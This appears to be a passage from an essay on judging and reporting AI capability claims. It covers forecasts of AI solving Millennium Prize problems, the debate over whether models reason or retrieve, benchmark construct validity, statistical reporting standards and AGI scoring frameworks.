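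Some people have changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that a year earlier he doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge. He stopped doubting this once they were solving important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that makes AI forecasting systems, so the change wasn't against his interests.

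### What the experts predicted

A forecast records what someone expected before anyone knew the result, so the forecaster can't adjust it afterwards. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median estimate was 10% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2040.

Some doubters thought the current approach could not solve any of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. One wrote that a "pattern matching paradigm doesn't extend to the deep creativity required", and several called for entirely new architectures. Another expert quoted the institute's president as saying in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half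 of solving one of the problems. He turned out to mean the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

Williams reports that OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, 20 months after that statement. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The evening before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away, and he advised against being sure.

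Oddly, LEAP's question about 2027 could still end in a "no". Murphy and colleagues give the exact criteria:

- By 31 December 2027, the Clay Institute must credibly report a solution, either by AI or by people who testify to substantial help from AI.
- Help is substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".
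- Without a credible report from Clay, the answer is no.

Clay waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so the Navier–Stokes prize can't come before September 2028. The question requires only a report, but Clay may not want to commit early. The specialists could also find their decision difficult. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. If it is correct, a strict panellist might say that mathematics didn't need Claude's help.

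The 10% figure is therefore a poor measure of what experts thought AI could do. Many who gave low figures cited the two-year rule, and someone who fully expected a solution in 2026 could have answered 2%. The forecasts for 2040 are a better measure, because a delay of a few years at Clay would hardly affect them. A quarter of the experts still gave about 30% or less, and a tenth gave 10% or less.

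| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert, 2025: Millennium problem by the end of 2027 | 10% chance | Two solved by November 2026, though the question remains formally open |
| Superforecasters, 2026: a further Millennium problem by the end of the year | 10% chance | Riemann hypothesis proved in November |
| Median LEAP expert, late 2025: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
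| Median LEAP expert, 2025: best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Benjamin Todd, March 2025: best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in a survey expected models to reach 33% only at the end of 2030, but that GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the leading models before it had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks in percentages.

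FrontierMath contains problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Its scores in the table come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, in which the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) assessed 18 months of forecasts. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this conclusion fits his earlier view, although he also criticises his own forecasts.

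The misses in the table aren't independent, because one unexpected acceleration could have caused all of them. They also concern only mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Within those fields, these results are strong evidence against the claim that current methods had a low ceiling, but they don't show how the models work. The expert who wrote about pattern matching combined two claims, that models match patterns and that matching patterns can't produce deep creativity. Someone who believes that models reason will respond to the proofs by dropping the first claim, while a sceptic can drop the second and conclude that pattern matching can achieve much more than people thought. The expert could also keep both claims by denying that the proofs needed deep creativity, and Williams says that it is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof contains ideas that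 will be useful elsewhere. Those who called for new architectures can keep their view too, since a language model paired with Lean is arguably a new architecture.

### What retrieval predicts

Experiments can test Kambhampati's claim that language models do approximate retrieval only if the claim rules out some results. He does make predictions from it, but some of them don't help decide whether models retrieve or reason. For example, he expects models to improve fastest in mathematics and code, where they can learn from checked examples. Researchers who think models reason would expect the same, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers.

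The renamed planning problems were a better test. A system that retrieves by familiar words should fail when those words are replaced, and GPT-4 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well with random names as with ordinary ones, so retrieval by familiar words doesn't explain its performance. Gemini also lost no more problems in the domains it failed to recognise than in those it recognised, which counts against the reply that newer models retrieve by a problem's structure instead of its vocabulary.

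Researchers also disagree about whether models can check their own answers. For someone who reasons, checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but Kambhampati saw no basis for assuming this of a model that retrieves its guesses. Two 2023 studies from his laboratory found that models did worse when they critiqued their own answers, because they rejected correct ones and accepted wrong ones. If Bubeck's account of the unit distance proof is right, however, the model produced a long, correct argument without any outside checker. That would be very hard for a system that couldn't distinguish good steps from bad ones, unless it was lucky or OpenAI picked the proof from many attempts. Quanta Magazine reported that the solution came "in one shot".

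Errors may be more informative than successes. A system that retrieves answers should tend to give familiar ones, such as 12 for 7 + 5 in base 9, where the correct answer is 13, while one that applies the right rule but sometimes slips should make more scattered errors. People also tend to give familiar answers, so researchers have to compare how strong the tendency is in models and in people.

The two accounts become hard to separate if the retrieved pieces can be very general. Suppose a model retrieves the rule "if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true", applies it to a subject it has never seen, checks the result and uses it to choose the next rule. The model would be retrieving at every step but would also meet Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition of reasoning as a search. To keep his account distinct, Kambhampati would have to limit how abstract the retrieved pieces can be,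 or say how quickly accuracy should fall as equally difficult problems become less like the training data, but his 2024 definition does neither.

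## How claims about a capability should be reported

Claims about what a model can do are often as vague as Kambhampati's account of how models work. The people making them have usually seen a test score, but their readers need to know whether the test measures the ability and how much of the claim the score supports.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. For example, one question in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model with a stereotype about men may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly and overlooks the missing information. A low score on BBQ could therefore mean either bias or weak reasoning.

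*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. The accuracy score from BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

The study also gives reason to doubt that reasoning benchmarks measure something separate from knowledge. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. The team then predicted which questions each model would answer correctly, using either one ability score for two benchmarks or a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the prediction by only 0.011 when one benchmark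 tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning.

This doesn't prove that the two kinds of test measure the same thing. Among children aged four to twelve, those with bigger feet read better, because feet and reading skills both grow with age. Model size may have a similar effect here, since the open models in the study had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion weights, and larger models tend to be better at most things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. They also found that a shared scoring method predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

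### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark makers handle construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini to remove papers that didn't fit, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these by hand and kept 445, of which 18.5% were about reasoning. The experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its makers concluded.

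| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Define it in a way that is widely agreed | About 41% |
| Offer evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compare the results with a human baseline | 32% |
| Give uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

These figures are approximate, since most papers had only one main reviewer. On the 46 papers that two experts reviewed, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

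Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to anyone who builds a benchmark:

- Define the ability and say which parts of it the test leaves out.
- Measure only that ability. If answers must follow a strict format, test separately whether models can produce the format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so they don't show how a model copes with awkward ones.
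- Say which questions come from older tests, and what weaknesses they bring with them.
- Check for contamination and keep some questions secret.
- Report the number of questions and the uncertainty of the scores.
- Study the errors to see whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some other reason.
- Explain why the test is a valid measure of the ability.

They apply this advice to GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark from which Mirzadeh and colleagues made their variants, and judge it generally valid for school mathematics. But the benchmark's makers also present it as a probe of "informal reasoning", and say that reading comprehension is part of the difficulty. Moving from "solves school mathematics problems" to "reasons logically" therefore requires an argument beyond the score.

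### What a usable claim states

Several organisations have published rules for reporting test results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for independent testers. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is what researchers disagree about most. ISED, a Canadian government department, published a companion piece, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which does discuss interpretation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, has the most detailed rules on comparisons with people. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) prepares a reporting framework from 52 earlier papers and checks how many published results meet it.

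| Item | What to state | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as the capability, and what the test leaves out | International Network |
| Exact model and date | Version, settings, prompts and day of the test | ISED, except for the day |
| Scaffold and tools | The software around the model and what the model may use | Reuel and colleagues |
| Computing budget | Limits on tokens, time or money | Reuel and colleagues, for tokens |
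| Attempts | How many per problem, and whether one success is enough | ISED, in general terms |
| Number of items | How many problems, and how the testers chose them | Bean and colleagues |
| Uncertainty | An interval around each score | ISED |
| Human comparison | How many people, their qualifications, their time and their resources | *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
| Contamination | Which checks the testers made, and what they found | Bean and colleagues |
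| Known failures | What the model gets wrong, and the likely reason | Bean and colleagues |
| Range of tasks | The situations to which the result applies | ISED |

Leaving out one of these items can mislead readers about what a score means. Suppose a report says a model solved 82% of a set of problems, but omits that it had five attempts at each and needed only one to succeed. A model with an independent 29% chance of success on each attempt would score the same. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the scaffold can matter as much.

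The date of a test is becoming more important because many products now have a memory. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that such a system changes with use, so two people's copies may behave differently over time. A test at release describes the system only as it was on that day.

Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models in a database. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test, most often the token limit. Every result for agents lacked the evaluation's plan and limits. Some of this information may exist in documents that the database doesn't cover, so the true gap could be smaller.

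For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Chance could explain some of these differences. A model with a true success rate of 82%, tested on two different sets of 200 questions, would get scores at least five percentage points apart about one time in five.

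Publishing every test question risks contamination, so ISED advises testers to hold some back. Outsiders then can't check whether those questions are any good and have to rely on a description of how the testers wrote them.

### Claims that need more than a test

Some claims about language models are too broad for any single test to support. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) examines five: that the models are robust, that they outperform all other methods, that they owe their success to scale, that they are a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that they have "emergent" properties. The paper criticises researchers for repeating these claims and seldom mentioning the caveats, but it doesn't say that the claims are completely false.

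Researchers use "emergent" in at least four ways. It can describe an ability that nobody trained the model to have, one that the model learned from its pre-training data, one that only larger models have, or one that appears suddenly as models grow. The first two are close to opposites. An ability may also seem to appear suddenly because of the scoring rule, just as a small loss of accuracy per move can look like a collapse in the Tower of Hanoi.

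The paper's advice to define vague terms is as useful as ever, though some of its evidence is out of date, such as the trouble that models of the time had with simple sums. Rogers and Luccioni also ask researchers not to use closed commercial models as baselines, because nobody can check them for contamination and a company can change them at any time. That advice is harder to follow now that closed models are the strongest, though the paper accepts that some studies of them, such as audits, are useful.

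### "The model can plan"

Suppose a company gives a model 200 planning problems, and the model solves 164 (82%). The testers replace the names of the actions with random words, and the model solves 118 (59%). The company then announces that the model can plan.

Another 200 problems of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify this uncertainty accurately. A simple method is the Wilson interval. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the interval is

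(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate about 95% of the time. In this example, the interval runs from 76% to 87% for the ordinary problems and from 52% to 66% for the renamed ones.

The company can therefore say that the model solves more than three quarters of such problems, but not that it solves more than 80%, because a true rate of 78% would also fit the result. For renamed problems, it can just barely claim that the model solves more than half.

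The interval assumes that the 200 problems are independent. If the testers made ten versions of each of 20 problems, the real uncertainty would be larger. The interval also covers only problems of the same kind, so it doesn't show how the model would do on longer ones.

The drop of 23 percentage points is too large to be luck. If the two sets contained different problems, the 95% interval for the drop is about 14 to 31 points. If they contained the same problems with different names in them, the company should also report how many problems the model solved in only one version. At one extreme, if the model solved 46 problems only with the ordinary names and none only with the new ones, the interval would narrow to about 17 to 29 points.

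When a report compares a model with people, the human score needs an interval too. Of the 50 people who tried Valmeekam and colleagues' Blocks World problems, 39 found a valid plan, which gives an interval of 65% to 87%. If the company's problems were similar, the model's score of 82% wouldn't show whether it plans better or worse than people.

A claim that these numbers support could read as follows. Everything in it except the scores and intervals is invented.

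> On 3 November 2026, version 2.1 of our model wrote valid plans for 164 of 200 Blocks World problems with three to five blocks (82%; 95% interval 76–87%). A valid plan is a list of possible actions that reaches the goal. The model had no tools, one attempt per problem and a limit of 32,000 tokens, and a program checked every plan. With random words in place of the usual names, it solved 118 of the same problems (59%; 52–66%). Most of its failed plans involved moving a block that had another block on top. We generated the problems after the model's training cutoff, but its training data probably contains many similar ones. We did not test people, longer problems or problems without a solution.

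This is too long for a headline. A shorter version would be "The model solves about four in five small block puzzles, and about three in five when the words are unfamiliar." If planning means producing valid plans, either version supports the claim that the model can often plan in small, fully described problems. Readers still can't tell whether the model works its plans out or recalls them, or how well it would plan something less fully described, such as a wedding.

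### Reporting many capabilities at once

One way to summarise many capabilities is to add up their scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10% of the total. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. Planning belongs to "on-the-spot reasoning", along with deduction, induction and some other skills. GPT-4 earned none of the ten points in that category and GPT-5 earned seven. Marcus, a frequent critic of AI, is a co-author of the paper.

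A total score hides important differences. GPT-5 earned no points for storing new long-term memories. A system with that weakness and full marks for everything else would score 90%, even though it could not remember what it did yesterday. The total also depends on the equal weights, which are meant to reward breadth. Leaving vision, hearing and speed out of the total would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63%.

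Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that earlier efforts, including the one just described, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The framework they developed at Google DeepMind also has ten categories, but it gives a profile instead of a total. Testers would give the same secret tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each category, the profile would show what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

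The profiles in the paper are all invented, and the paper says that good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It proposes testing whole systems with their built-in tools, but acknowledges that a model would then seem more intelligent with a better scaffold, much as a person might with a calculator. Its definition of reasoning normally excludes "automatic pattern matching". But the framework is supposed to judge what a system accomplishes, not how, and a test that looks only at answers can't apply that exclusion.

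Separate categories are useful only if their tests measure different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities come from a theory based on people's test results, and models' abilities may be structured differently. Desai and colleagues found that tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models in nearly the same way, so separate scores for the two may not measure separate abilities. The two frameworks also divide abilities differently. Burnell and colleagues count planning as an executive function, separate from reasoning, so a "reasoning score" wouldn't mean the same thing in both.

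Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence altogether and measure generality, meaning how well a model does across many tasks. They argue that researchers can't agree on what intelligence is, and that scores on tests such as ARC-AGI don't reliably predict which models people prefer or which do well at practical tasks. If *f*(*t*) is a model's score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and Q is the distribution of tasks, generality is the expected score:

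E[*f*(*t*)], for tasks *t* that come from Q.

This avoids defining intelligence, but someone still has to choose Q. Suppose a model solves 90% of mathematics tasks and 30% of legal ones. Its generality is 84% if nine tasks in ten are mathematical and 36% if nine in ten are legal. Hendrycks and colleagues at least state their weights.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average isn't enough, since one model may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails trivial ones. They add a second measure, generality, which is higher when a model's successes are concentrated within a narrow range of difficulty. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, their formula rates a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder as about 32 times as general as one that solves everything. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models of similar overall ability.

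For most purposes a profile of separate scores is more useful than a single number, because readers can apply their own weights. A hospital might care about errors in reasoning but not about musical judgement, which counts towards Hendrycks and colleagues' total. Each score should come with its own interval and a list of the tasks behind it.

### Whether to write "reasoning"

Writers can use the word "reasoning" without comment, define it or avoid it. The case for using it without comment is that readers know roughly what it means. We also say that a calculator adds without implying that it understands numbers. But specialists don't agree on the meaning, as AAAI's survey showed, so two experts can take "the model reasons" to mean different things.

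A one-sentence definition makes clear what a claim about a capability means. Where no agreed definition exists, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what the word excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning. But later reports tend to omit the definition. A paper may explain on its second page that "reasoning" means solving puzzles in several steps, and a newspaper may then report only that AI can reason.

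Replacing a word like "reasoning" with a description of the result, such as "solves renamed planning problems", makes a claim hard to misread and is consistent with McDermott's warning about wishful mnemonics. But some replacements, such as "approximate retrieval", are themselves theories of how models work, just as "reasoning" is when it is defined by the process used. Neutral terms can also obscure why a result matters, since few people care about block puzzles for their own sake.

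A sensible compromise is to name the task wherever a result appears, especially in titles and summaries, which people quote most. Writers can then use "reasoning" when they draw a conclusion from the result, provided they define it in the same sentence, as in "The model reasons, in the sense that it reaches correct conclusions in problems of a kind it hasn't seen." Writers who mean that the model follows a certain process should use the word only if they have evidence about that process. "Reasoning model" is harder to avoid because it is now the usual name for a type of product.

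### Reporting what experts think

Opinions need the same care as test scores. "Most AI researchers think that language models can't reason" could be a summary of Højer and colleagues' survey, and it would mislead in several ways. A better report would be:

Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers, most of them academics in north-western Europe or North America, completed an online survey about intelligence. Asked to tick what current systems "such as ChatGPT" lack, 59% ticked reasoning, defined in the survey as "logical inference". They couldn't answer "unsure" or "it depends" for individual items. Another 86 people began the survey but didn't finish it. Respondents weren't asked which models they had used.

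Readers need the exact wording of a survey question because respondents answered only that question. People forget this when they cite AAAI's result on scaling as if it were about reasoning. Readers also need the answer options, because people with the same opinion may leave the question blank, choose "weakly agree" or choose "it depends", depending on the options they are given.

A survey should report the share of respondents who declined to answer or qualified their answers next to its main result, because leaving them out can raise a percentage, as it did with Michael and colleagues' 51%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no such figures for what "most experts agree" on. It also helps to know who employs the respondents. ISED asks testers to disclose their ties to a model's developer, and a survey could likewise report the answers of people who work for AI companies separately.

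A survey's dates show which models existed, but not which ones respondents had in mind. In January 2025, someone who had used only GPT-4 could truthfully say that language models fail almost all renamed planning problems, while a colleague who had tried o1-preview could say that they solve about half. A survey can avoid this by naming a model in the question, or asking respondents which was the most capable model they used in the past month and what they used it for.
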